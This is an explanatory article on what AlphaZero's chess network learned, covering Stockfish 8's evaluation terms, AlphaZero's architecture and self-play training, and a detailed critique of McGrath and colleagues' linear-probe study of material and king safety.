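# What AlphaZero's chess network learned about material and king safety

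## How chess engines evaluate a position, and how AlphaZero learned to

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, introduced it in December 2017. It learned each game by playing against itself, starting from random moves. DeepMind gave it no human games to study and did not tell it how much each chess piece is worth. In chess, it soon beat Stockfish 8, the engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship.

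Human players judge a chess position partly by material and king safety. Material is the pieces each side has, weighted by what each type is worth, and king safety is how exposed a king is to attack. AlphaZero's training included neither idea. Researchers have since examined its neural network to find out whether it had learned such ideas anyway.

### Why looking ahead is not enough

A chess program picks a move by trying out the legal moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. If it could follow every line to checkmate or a draw, it would need no judgement, because the rules give the result of a finished game. But there are too many lines to follow. With 30 legal moves in each position, a fair figure for the middle of a game, eight half-moves (four by each side) produce about 656 billion lines. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning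 Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero, gives Stockfish's speed as 70 million positions a second. At that rate, checking the final position of every line would take more than two and a half hours, and the game would usually still be far from over.

So the program has to stop somewhere and score an unfinished position, which it does with an evaluation function. This function takes the position as it stands and returns a score for one side. Traditional engines express the score in pawns, so +1 means roughly "as good as being one pawn up". The search then carries the scores back to the current position. On its own turns the program takes the move with the highest score, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the reply that is worst for it (programmers call this minimax). Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess for at least four decades, reaches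 the same answer faster by skipping any branch that cannot change the choice.

An evaluation function of this kind is unreliable when captures are pending. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, a count of the pieces shows a gain of one pawn, even though the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore plays out pending captures in a short extra search before it scores the position.

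### Stockfish 8 and its hand-written terms

For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the evaluation function themselves. Stockfish 8 is a good specimen, and it matters here for a second reason: researchers borrowed its terms as their definitions of human chess ideas. Silver and colleagues give its form as

$$v(s, w) = \phi(s)^{\top} w$$

where $s$ is the position, $\phi(s)$ is a list of features that people designed, and $w$ is a list of weights that the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Multiply each feature by its weight, add everything up, and the result is the score.

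Material is the most familiar feature. The conventional values are 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight, 3 for a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The king has no point value because losing it ends the game. A player who gives up a rook for a bishop is two points down. Stockfish 8 replaces these round numbers with its own values, which change as the game goes on.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues took the rest of the terms from Stockfish 8's public functions in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the main study of what AlphaZero's chess network learned. The group came from DeepMind and Google Brain, with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik as a co-author. They chose Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail.

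| Term in Stockfish 8 | What it scores |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of each piece on the board |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Pawns | Pawn structure: isolated, doubled, connected or blocked pawns |
| Knights, bishops, rooks, queens | How well each type stands, such as a rook on a file without pawns |
| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack |
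| King safety | Attackers near the king and the shelter around it |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, and pawns that can safely advance to attack something bigger |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with more credit near promotion |
| Space | Safe squares behind the front line on the four central files |

Each term has one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, because a feature's importance can change between the two. For example, a king should hide behind its pawns while the queens are on the board, but it becomes a useful active piece once they are gone. Stockfish estimates how far the game has progressed and mixes the two values accordingly. A feature worth 0.8 of a pawn in the middlegame and 0.2 in the endgame counts for 0.5 at the halfway point. For most terms, Stockfish also computes separate scores for White and Black and subtracts one from the other.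 Counting all these variants, McGrath and colleagues had 93 numbers from Stockfish, but they concentrated on the differences between the sides after mixing, which Stockfish uses in its final score.

King safety is the most complicated entry in the table. According to McGrath and colleagues, it depends on the number and type of pieces that attack squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter and the number of pawns near it, with penalties for weaknesses such as standing on a side of the board that has no pawns. These factors interact. One common formula, from the Chessprogramming wiki's *King Safety*, multiplies the total value of the attacks near the king by a percentage that depends on how many pieces take part: 0% for one attacker, 50% for two, 75% for three and 88% for four. If the attacks total 100 points, the defender's penalty is 0 with one attacker and 50 with two. The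 formula is a general illustration and should not be read as Stockfish 8's own, but it shows why king safety is harder to score than material. An engine can give a queen a value without looking at the rest of the board, but the value of the queen's attack on a king depends on how many other pieces take part.

### What goes into AlphaZero's network, and what comes out

AlphaZero has no list of terms. In their place it has one neural network, which Silver and colleagues write as

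$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_{\theta}(s)$$

The network takes a position $s$ and outputs a probability for every possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a single number for the position, $v$. Training adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, which start as random numbers.

The input is a stack of 119 grids, or planes, each with one entry per square of the board (8×8×119). Twelve planes show where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side. For example, the plane for the mover's knights holds a 1 on each square occupied by one of those knights and a 0 everywhere else. Two more planes record whether the position has occurred before, since a third occurrence is a draw. The network receives these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven planes give the colour of the side to move, the castling rights of both sides (four planes),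 the move number, and the count of moves without progress, which is used for the fifty-move draw rule. The program always turns the board to face the player whose move it is.

The input marks a queen and a pawn the same way, with a 1 on the plane for that type of piece. A conventional material count is still very easy to compute by summing each piece plane, multiplying the sums by 1, 3, 3, 5 or 9, and subtracting the opponent's total from the mover's. King safety takes more computation because it depends on which pieces attack which squares and what stands in the way. This difference affects how impressive it is to find either concept inside the network.

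Between input and output sit 20 residual blocks, processing stages that all have the same shape. After each one the network holds 256 numbers for every square, an array of 8×8×256, or 16,384 numbers in total. These are the activations of that layer; McGrath and colleagues count each block as one layer. From one block to the next the array changes by this rule:

$$\mathbf{z}^{l} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^{l}(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\right)$$

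Here $\mathbf{z}^{l}$ is the array after block $l$, $g^{l}$ is the computation that the block performs, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The plus sign means that each block adds to the array it received instead of replacing it, so useful information from an early block can reach the last one nearly unchanged.

The new computation $g^{l}$ consists of two convolutions. A convolution calculates new numbers for each square from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same formula across the board. Information can therefore travel only one square per convolution, so a bishop in one corner cannot affect the numbers for a king in the opposite corner until at least seven convolutions have run. McGrath and colleagues likewise note that the network has to build up long-range moves over several blocks.

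Two output heads read the array after block 20. The policy head gives $\mathbf{p}$, which has an entry for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the entries for illegal moves to zero. The value head, which is AlphaZero's evaluation function, gives $v$, an estimate of the game's result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. Stockfish's score can keep rising as a side wins more pieces, but $v$ cannot exceed +1, a certain win, so a second extra queen hardly changes it.

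### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero looks ahead by searching about 80,000 positions a second, far fewer than Stockfish. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, though the steps described here involve no randomness despite the name. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves down the tree. At every step it favours moves with a high probability from the policy head and good average values so far, and also moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result feeds into the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the moves with the most visits are the ones that did best in the search. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move.

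This averaging differs substantially from minimax. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network will make some odd errors, and that minimax carries the largest of them to the top of the tree, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel them. This is their explanation for why combining a neural network with averaging works, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

Most of the research on human concepts excludes the search. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone to capture what they call the "intuitive" side of chess, as opposed to calculation. AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from the network and the search together, so a finding about the network describes the quick judgement that guides the search.

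### How it learns from its own games

Training is a loop. The current network plays games against itself, with 800 simulations behind each move. Each finished game supplies a result $z$, and each position in it supplies $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the share of the simulations that went to each move. The training program then adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

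The term $(z - v)^2$ penalises bad predictions of the result. If the value head gives 0.2 for a position and the player to move goes on to win, the penalty is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}$ penalises differences between the policy head's probabilities and the share of simulations the search gave each move. If 70% of the simulations went to a move that the policy head had given a probability of only 10%, that move contributes −0.7 × log 0.1, or about 1.61. If the policy head had given it 70%, the contribution would have been about 0.25. The network therefore learns to predict immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find, and the next round of search starts from better predictions.

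The last term, $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, is a small, general-purpose penalty on large parameters that discourages the network from memorising its training positions.

The first of these penalties is the one that could bring material or king safety into the evaluation. The value head is trained only to predict who wins. If players who are a queen down nearly always lose, a network that takes queens into account will predict better than one that doesn't, so training pushes the parameters that way. The same goes for exposed kings, if the opponent in these self-play games is good enough to exploit them.

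Silver and colleagues trained the chess network for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions in each step. Training used 44 million games and took nine hours on thousands of Google's specialised chips. McGrath and colleagues trained their own networks for a million steps and saved a copy, or checkpoint, every 1,000 steps so they could examine when in training a concept appeared. In their set-up, only 20% of the self-play games had to continue to the end. In the others, a side resigned once the network estimated its expected score at 5% or less. Some of the results used in training therefore came from the network's own estimates, though not from human judgement.

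### What people did supply

Silver and colleagues list all the game knowledge they built into AlphaZero. The network's planes match the grid of the board. The search uses the rules to generate legal moves and recognise a finished game. The rules also determine what the planes encode, such as castling and repetition. The typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random noise that keeps self-play varied, and games that go on too long count as draws. The list includes no piece values, opening books or advice about kings.

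Programs had learned parts of chess from self-play before AlphaZero. Silver and colleagues mention work by Donald Beal and Martin Smith, whose program started from random piece values and found better ones by playing itself. But people had already decided that each piece has a value, and the program only had to find the numbers. NeuroChess, an early neural-network program, used 175 features that people had designed. AlphaZero had no parameter set aside for the value of a rook or for king safety. Its design isn't specific to chess either. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the same combination of tree search and 20 residual blocks learned Go, chess and shogi, although a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

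If a human concept appears in AlphaZero's chess network, it most likely came from the game itself, since the network did not learn by copying people. Many other neural networks learn from human text or labels, so a human concept in one of them may simply be copied from its training data.

### Leela and NNUE

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders who want to repeat the tests have to use other engines. Two come up repeatedly, but neither can be assumed to be as free of human ideas as AlphaZero.

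Leela Chess Zero is an open-source project that began in January 2018 as an attempt to reproduce AlphaZero, using computer time donated by volunteers to generate self-play games. The early Leela networks used residual blocks and had a policy head and a value head, much like the original. In 2022 the project moved to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer treats the 64 squares as a sequence and can combine information from any two squares in a single layer, so information about a distant bishop no longer has to pass through seven convolutions to reach the king's square. By late 2024 most Leela networks were also trained on stored data from earlier self-play runs instead of new games of their own. Because of these changes, a concept may appear in different layers, or at a different point in training, than it did in AlphaZero.

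NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which Yu Nasu invented for shogi in 2018, is less like AlphaZero's network. It is a small network that gives a score but no move probabilities, and it works inside an ordinary alpha-beta search. In its original form, the input describes where every piece stands relative to the king. A move changes only a few of those inputs, so the engine can update the first layer without recomputing it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Describing pieces relative to the king also makes king safety easier to learn than it is from AlphaZero's input planes.

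The training target is different too. AlphaZero's value head learned from the results of games. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, NNUE learned to imitate an engine's evaluations of millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. If that engine has a hand-written evaluation, the network can pick up human ideas about material and king safety from the scores. The source of the data shifted for later versions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, billions of the positions used to train the NNUE of Stockfish 14, in 2021, came from the Leela team. A human concept in an NNUE network is therefore weaker evidence of independent learning than the same concept in AlphaZero, and how much weaker depends on the version.

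Stockfish adopted NNUE in August 2020 but kept its hand-written evaluation for another three years. At first, according to the wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, the network scored positions with fairly even material and the old code scored the rest. The developers then deleted the old evaluation. In the message reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they explained that it made up about a quarter of the code, no longer mattered for the engine's strength, and had not led to the hoped-for improvements in the network. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the removal to Stockfish 16, of 30 June 2023, but that looks slightly too early, because the build in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), which carries the same message, has a timestamp of 11 July. Since the removal, Stockfish has had no hand-written king-safety term of the old kind. Small hand-written parts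 may well survive around the network, perhaps including a simple material count, but only older versions have the full set of human terms in the table above.

### Three meanings of "AlphaZero understands king safety"

Someone who says that AlphaZero understands king safety could mean at least three things, and they need different experiments.

1. Can the concept be read from the network? That is, does some simple calculation on the activations, such as the weighted sum that researchers call a linear probe, recover Stockfish's king-safety score?
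2. Does the concept help to predict the evaluation? If you know the king-safety score of a position, can you make a better guess at $v$?
3. Does the network use the concept? If you changed the information about king safety inside the network and left the rest alone, would $v$ or the choice of move change?

Finding a concept in the network's activations, or showing that it predicts the network's evaluation $v$, does not show that the network uses it. McGrath and colleagues point out that the network has to pass the positions of the pieces through all its layers, because the policy head needs them to find legal moves. A material count could therefore be readable from the last layer even if the value head ignored it. Similarly, a player with an exposed king is often behind in other ways too, so the king-safety score could track $v$ without being part of how the network calculates it. McGrath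 and colleagues describe their probes as a measure of correlation "and not causation in any forms". Finding out what the network uses requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

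## Reading material and king safety from AlphaZero's activations

If AlphaZero's network holds something like a king-safety score, a simple calculation on its activations should recover it. McGrath and colleagues tried this for 209 chess concepts, layer by layer and at successive points in training. They released the study as a preprint in November 2021 and published a shorter version in *PNAS* a year later. The two versions mostly agree, but they label some material measures differently, which affects what one can conclude about material.

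### The concepts and the positions

A concept in this study is any function that takes the network's input and returns a number:

$$c: \mathbb{R}^{d_0} \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here $d_0$ is the number of entries in the input, which is 7,616 for AlphaZero's 119 planes. One very simple function in the preprint returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Stockfish 8's king-safety function is also a concept, though it takes far more code.

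Besides the 93 numbers from Stockfish, McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 concepts of their own. Most of these are narrower than Stockfish's terms, and so less ambiguous. Several concern the king: whether the player to move is in check, how many squares around the enemy king a side attacks, and whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. One counts material using the conventional piece values. The others cover forks, pins, open files, possible captures and many pawn formations. The researchers converted "White" and "Black" to "mine" and "opponent's" to match AlphaZero's input.

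The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, a large database of human chess. The researchers calculated the value of every concept for every position, ran the positions through the network and recorded the activations. After deleting duplicates, they drew 100,000 positions for training each probe, 30,000 for choosing its settings and 30,000 for the final test. For yes/no concepts they used equal numbers of yes and no positions, so rare concepts had fewer training positions (as few as 50,363).

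The study split its data by position, not by game, so one position from a game could be in the training set and another in the test set. A probe might then do well on a test position because it had trained on nearly the same one. The effect is probably small, because the study sampled few positions from each game. Games of 80 half-moves would supply about 8 million positions, and the study drew 160,000 of them for a continuous concept, fewer than two per game on average.

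### The probe and its score

For a concept that takes a range of values, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer:

$$g(\mathbf{z}^{l}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{l} + b$$

The probe has one weight in $\mathbf{w}$ for each of the layer's 16,384 activations, plus a constant $b$. The researchers chose the weights that make this quantity as small as possible over the $N$ training positions:

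$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{l}_{n} + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

The sum on the left is the average squared error. The term $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$ is the total of the weights' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets how much that total counts. Each probe uses whichever $\lambda$ out of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 worked best on positions set aside for choosing it.

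This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is why the probe is called sparse. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit coincidences in its training positions. The probe is also linear, because a more flexible one could compute king safety from the positions of the pieces, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

For yes/no concepts, the researchers passed the weighted sum through the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In both cases, they kept the network's parameters fixed and trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, layer and checkpoint.

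They scored each probe on the test positions with

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $c_m$ is the true value of the concept in position $m$, $g_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the mean of the true values. Suppose four positions have king-safety scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5. The mean is 2, and the squared distances from it are 4, 1, 0 and 9, which add up to 14. If the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, its squared errors add up to 1.5, so $r^2$ is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89. A probe that answered 2 every time would get 0.

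A probe with a high $r^2$ can still make sizable errors. At an $r^2$ of 0.75, its typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. If Stockfish's scores in the test set had a standard deviation of two pawns, the probe would typically be off by about one pawn.

McGrath and colleagues score yes/no concepts by accuracy, rescaled so that 50% correct counts as 0, 75% as 0.5 and 100% as 1. They plot the scores for one concept against layer and training step, and call the result a what-when-where plot.

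### What the probes have to beat

Everything in layer 10 comes from the input, so the network can at best rearrange the information about the position, not add to it. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted picture, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to make sense of. A high $r^2$ therefore means that the network has represented a concept in a form that a weighted sum can recover.

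In the *PNAS* version, McGrath and colleagues connect this to predictive V-information, a formal measure of the information available to an observer with limited computing power. For an observer restricted to linear functions, it is proportional to the $r^2$ of the best linear function. The penalty can keep their probes from being the best linear function, so the probes' scores are more likely to understate the accessible information than to overstate it.

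They compared the probes with three baselines, of which the preprint lists only two as controls:

- **The raw input.** A probe trained directly on the input planes shows how much of a concept was available before the network did anything. It appears as layer 0 in the plots.
- **An untrained network.** Each layer has more than twice as many numbers as the input, and even random parameters will mix the input in new ways, some of them useful by luck. Probing the network at step 0 shows how much this contributes. The *PNAS* version names this baseline explicitly.
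- **Random targets.** The researchers replaced the concept with a random number for each position. In the *PNAS* version they report a score of zero everywhere.

The input and the untrained network are good baselines. If a concept can't be read from either but can be read from layer 10 of the trained network, training must have made it readable.

The random targets are much less informative. A fresh random number has no connection to the board, so nothing could predict it on positions the probe had not seen, and the score was bound to be about zero unless the procedure had a serious fault. A harder test, which none of the three baselines provides, would use a target that depends on the board but has no chess meaning, such as a count of attacked squares with an arbitrary weight for each square. If training made that target readable too, the rise in $r^2$ would be weaker evidence about human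 concepts in particular.

### What became readable

McGrath and colleagues give most prominence to their result for Stockfish 8's total score, the sum of all its terms. From 64,000 training steps onwards, probes predict this score with an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers. The $r^2$ is very low early in training, climbs substantially only after 16,000 steps and levels off at about 128,000.

Many other concepts follow a similar course, often starting to rise near 32,000 training steps out of a million. McGrath and colleagues report in *PNAS* that, in the trained network, the scores typically rise over the first ten layers and then stay flat. They infer that the network finishes computing these concepts about halfway through, and that the later blocks either choose between moves or compute features that the study did not include.

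A probe can reach a high $r^2$ for Stockfish's total score even if the network encodes king safety poorly, or in a way quite unlike Stockfish's, because material is part of the total and can be a large part. If material accounted for 70% of the variation in the total, a probe that recovered material perfectly and nothing else would have an $r^2$ of about 0.7.

Some concepts never became readable. McGrath and colleagues found that pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a side's only bishop, were over-represented among these failures. The probe's score for a few concepts stayed near zero throughout training. The researchers suspect the probe more than the network, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a pawn concept may need more weights and incur a larger penalty. This could also affect king safety, because Stockfish's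 king-safety score includes the pawns that shelter the king.

The team repeated the probes on a second AlphaZero network, trained from different random parameters, and describes the results as stable. This rules out one lucky training run as the explanation. However, readers have to judge the agreement by comparing two sets of plots. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, a Chess.com article on the preprint, Doggers quotes co-author Nenad Tomašev as saying that the agreement between training runs "is by no means absolute". Tomašev was talking about AlphaZero's learning in general, including its choice of openings, and not just the probes.

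### King safety

McGrath and colleagues report no $r^2$ for king safety in the text of their study. The values appear only in the appendix, in what-when-where plots for Stockfish's king-safety term. They come closest to describing a result in the *PNAS* version, where they discuss which concepts predict the value head's output and say that the plots for king safety, threats and mobility show a sharp rise in $r^2$ at about 32,000 steps.

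Training made Stockfish's king-safety score easier to read from the network's activations, and most of the improvement started at around the same time as for many other concepts. This is more significant than the same improvement would be for a simple piece count, because a weighted sum of the input planes adds each piece's contribution separately and cannot capture whether something blocks an attack on the king. But the text gives no number for how accurately the score can be read, and accuracy can rise sharply and still end up modest, so a claim such as "AlphaZero's network contains Stockfish's king-safety score" goes further than anything McGrath and colleagues state.

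The study's own king-related concepts have clearer definitions. Whether the player to move is in check becomes easier to read from the activations over the first several layers of the trained network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that those layers compute possible moves step by step, which fits the fact that each convolution spreads information across the board by one square.

The most interesting concept is whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move. Recognizing this from the board alone requires finding the opponent's possible checks and determining whether the king can escape or another piece can block the check or capture the attacker. McGrath and colleagues report high accuracy for this concept and, unlike for most others, the accuracy keeps improving throughout the network. The concept covers only the most immediate danger to a king, but it is much closer to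 king safety than a count of nearby pieces would be.

McGrath and colleagues concluded in the preprint that training led to at least one move of look-ahead inside the network. They softened this in the *PNAS* version, writing that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded". The later wording is easier to defend because a network could recognise many mating threats by pattern, such as a defended queen next to the enemy king, without going through the moves one at a time.

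Stockfish's threats term is a composite score for attacked and undefended pieces. Probes predict it relatively poorly, even though they accurately predict a specific threat such as the capture of a queen. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may weight the various threats differently from Stockfish, or that the information may be spread over too many activations for a sparse probe to capture. Both explanations could apply to king safety, which also combines many separate facts using weights that Stockfish's developers chose.

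### Four measures of material

Material looks like the easy case, but the results only make sense if one keeps four different measures apart.

| Measure | What it is | Where a probe can read it |
|---|---|---|
| One side's piece count | Pieces weighted 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 | Every layer, including the raw input, at every point in training |
| Piece-count difference | The mover's count minus the opponent's | Only after training, and better in deeper layers |
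| Stockfish's material term | Stockfish's own piece values, plus adjustments for the position, for one side minus the other | In well-trained networks, best in an early layer and much worse in later ones |
| Stockfish's imbalance term | Credit for combinations of pieces, such as two bishops | Early layers; past 100,000 steps, later layers become worse |

The labels in the publications don't always match this table. In a paragraph about the late-layer drop, McGrath and colleagues call one of the affected measures a "piece count difference". But in their list of concepts, the code name printed next to it refers to Stockfish's material term, and they also label the plot as Stockfish's material score. Read literally, the paragraph would contradict their finding that the simple difference gets easier to read with depth.

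The *PNAS* version introduces a different problem in its captions, which describe two neighbouring plots as Stockfish's material score and attach the note about the late-layer drop to one of them. In the preprint, that note belongs to the imbalance plot. Later in the *PNAS* text, McGrath and colleagues say probes can read imbalance from early layers but not from the last one, so the caption is most likely a mistake.

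One side's piece count is a weighted sum of the input planes, so it is unsurprising that a probe can read it anywhere. The difference between the two sides' counts is also a weighted sum of those planes, so it is puzzling that the study's probe doesn't find it in the input.

McGrath and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, and rough arithmetic supports their explanation. To count one side's material from the input, a probe needs a weight of 9 on each of the 64 squares of the queen plane, 5 on each square of the rook plane, 3 on each square of the knight and bishop planes, and 1 on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand. Those weights add up to 1,328, so with $\lambda$ at 0.003 the penalty is about 4. One side's material starts at 39 points and may fall to a handful by the end of a game. If its variance over the test positions were 100, guessing the mean every time would give a mean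 squared error of 100, so the probe would do much better by counting material and taking the penalty of 4.

For the difference, the weights double and the penalty rises to about 8. But in human games the sides are close to level most of the time. If the variance of the difference were 4, a probe that always answered "level" would have a loss of about 4, half that of a probe that got every position right. The variances are guesses, but they show how a sparse probe can fail to read information that is clearly present in the activations.

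In a deeper layer the penalty could be much lower, because a few weights are enough to read the material difference if the network stores it in a few activations. The improvement with depth suggests that training produced a compact summary of who is ahead in material, in addition to a copy of where the pieces stand. McGrath and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and this improvement is the probing study's best evidence that the network computes something like a material balance.

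Larger activations need smaller weights and so incur a smaller penalty, and the published formula does not rescale the activations first. A piece plane in the input contains only 0s and 1s, while activations in later layers can go up to 15, so part of the improvement could come from this difference in scale.

In well-trained networks, the $r^2$ for each of Stockfish's material, imbalance and threats terms peaks early and then falls sharply in the late layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information for a further calculation and then discard it, or may convert it into a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Either way, they think these terms are intermediate results that do not feed directly into the value or the choice of move.

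This is plausible for imbalance but less clear for material, because the simple piece-count difference becomes easier to read over the same layers. If the network had stopped keeping track of material, both that difference and Stockfish's material score should have become harder to read. Stockfish's score uses different piece values and adjusts for the position, and those parts seem most likely to have become unreadable. McGrath and colleagues did not probe the adjustments separately, so this is a guess.

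In their book *Game Changer* (2019), Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already concluded from AlphaZero's games that it treats material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8. McGrath and colleagues present the drop as evidence of the same difference inside the network. Doggers describes AlphaZero as following Stockfish's evaluation more and more closely during training and then diverging from it. This is slightly oversimplified, because only the later layers diverged, and probes can still read the imbalance term from the early layers of the fully trained network.

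### Twelve positions where Black's queen could be taken

McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst mistakes of the probe for Stockfish's total score, using layer 10 of the network after a million training steps. They took the positions above the 99.95th percentile of squared error, about 15 of the 30,000 in the test set. In 12 of them, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and White could take Black's queen in all 12.

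The likely explanation is that the researchers used Stockfish's evaluation function without the extra search that plays out pending captures. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White can recapture with a rook. The evaluation function puts White about nine points behind because White has no queen, but after the recapture both queens are gone and the game may be level.

AlphaZero has no extra search for captures, so its search can stop in the middle of an exchange, and the network then has to evaluate the position as it stands. McGrath and colleagues therefore argue that the network must contain some look-ahead that Stockfish's evaluation function does not need. The probe was trained to predict Stockfish's score from activations that apparently already took the capture into account. Its prediction was wrong when measured against that score, but was probably closer to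 the truth about the game.

White was temporarily a queen down in these positions, so a probe that only counted pieces would have agreed with Stockfish. The actual probe disagreed, which suggests that by layer 10 the network's assessment reflects what is about to happen to the pieces.

The two versions describe the positions a little differently. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues say that White can often take the queen without needing an exchange, and that the disagreement is greatest halfway through a trade of queens. In *PNAS*, they say that White can recapture the queen as part of an exchange. The *PNAS* account fits the explanation better. If Black had left a queen undefended with material otherwise level, Stockfish's score would be too low for White by a queen, but no trade would be under way.

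The largest errors could fall on positions halfway through an exchange even if the network had no look-ahead. Imperfect probes tend to underestimate extreme values, and the penalty on the weights makes this worse. Many positions in human games with a huge material deficit may be halfway through an exchange, because players who are really a queen down usually resign.

McGrath and colleagues partly answered this by applying t-SNE, a technique for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map designed to keep similar points together, to the activations from the same layer. The outliers grouped together, while many groups of positions with extreme Stockfish scores contained no outliers, so an extreme score was apparently not enough to produce a large error. But a map like this is weak evidence on its own. A more direct check would compare positions with the same Stockfish score, some with a queen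 about to be captured and some without, to see whether only those with the threatened queen produced large errors.

The researchers say this example came from the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and that they did not adjust the cutoff or search for a striking case. They expect the example to be exceptional, and think that in many cases a large error will just mean the probe failed.

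### From readable to represented

McGrath and colleagues say their main conclusion assumes that a network represents a concept if a linear probe can predict the concept from a layer's activations. In support of this assumption, they note that their sparse probes reached good accuracy using only a small fraction of the activations. If a probe had to combine thousands of activations to predict king safety, it might be computing the concept itself rather than reading it from the network. A probe with few non-zero weights is less able to do this.

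Sparsity also creates false negatives, where a probe scores low even though the network encodes the concept. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a channel of the network (one of its 256 numbers for each square) is positive on the enemy queen's square whenever the player to move can capture her, and zero elsewhere. The channel contains all the information, but the probe needs a separate weight for every square. On squares where players rarely lose a queen, a weight adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so the probe leaves those squares out and its $r^2$ stays below 1. The same would happen with kings. In most games the king castles and stays near a corner, so a sparse probe may detect danger there but miss it when the king is caught in the middle of the board, where detecting it often matters most.

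"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" suggests several replacements for its probes in future work. These include minimum description length probing, which also accounts for how hard a concept is to extract, and probes whose set of active weights depends on the position. The study used neither method. For now, a low probe score is poor evidence that the network lacks a concept.

The $r^2$ for king safety measures agreement with Stockfish's formula, which people wrote and tuned by 2016. If AlphaZero learned a better way to judge attacks, its $r^2$ would be lower. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any concept that combines facts with a judgement of their value, and they examined the outliers partly to find such differences in evaluation. The problem hardly arises for yes/no facts like check, which is a good reason to give the king-related facts more weight than Stockfish's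 king-safety score.

**Human games as test data.** AlphaZero learned from its own games, but McGrath and colleagues deliberately probed it on positions from human games. If they had tested each checkpoint on its own games, $r^2$ might have risen just because the games became more sensible. Because they used the same positions for every checkpoint, any change in $r^2$ must come from the network.

Early in training, the network had seen mostly chaotic games, so low probe scores from that period may partly reflect its unfamiliarity with positions from human games. Human games also have regularities, such as early castling and timely resignation, that a probe's predictions can depend on. Testing the trained probes on AlphaZero's self-play positions would show whether they still work without those regularities.

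The method can only test for concepts that people can write down as a program that calculates the right answer for every position. Chess engines include many such programs, but most subjects have nothing comparable. The Alignment Forum post *[linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* welcomes the study as progress and raises this worry about less clear-cut domains. Even within chess, McGrath and colleagues say their list covers only a small part of what players have worked out over the centuries.

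Confounded concepts are the most serious problem in probing for king safety. An exposed king often occurs alongside other disadvantages, so a probe may predict part of the king-safety score by detecting one of those instead.

If the number of pieces on the board predicted king safety, a probe could already use that at layer 0, so the raw-input baseline would account for it. But the baseline cannot account for anything that the network computes itself. Training teaches the network to predict who will win, so the later layers must contain that prediction in some form. If the predicted result had a correlation of 0.5 with Stockfish's king-safety score, a probe that read only the predicted result would reach an $r^2$ of 0.25 for king safety, without using any separate king-safety information. That $r^2$ would also rise during training, as it would for a real concept.

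In *PNAS*, McGrath and colleagues mention causal alternatives to their probes but decide against them, because those methods require a diagram of what influences what, and a wrong diagram could misdescribe how the network works. This is reasonable for a first survey of 209 concepts.

An easier check would be to train and test the king-safety probe only on positions where material is level and the value head's output is close to zero, then see how much of the $r^2$ remains. If most of it remained, neither material nor the predicted result could explain it.

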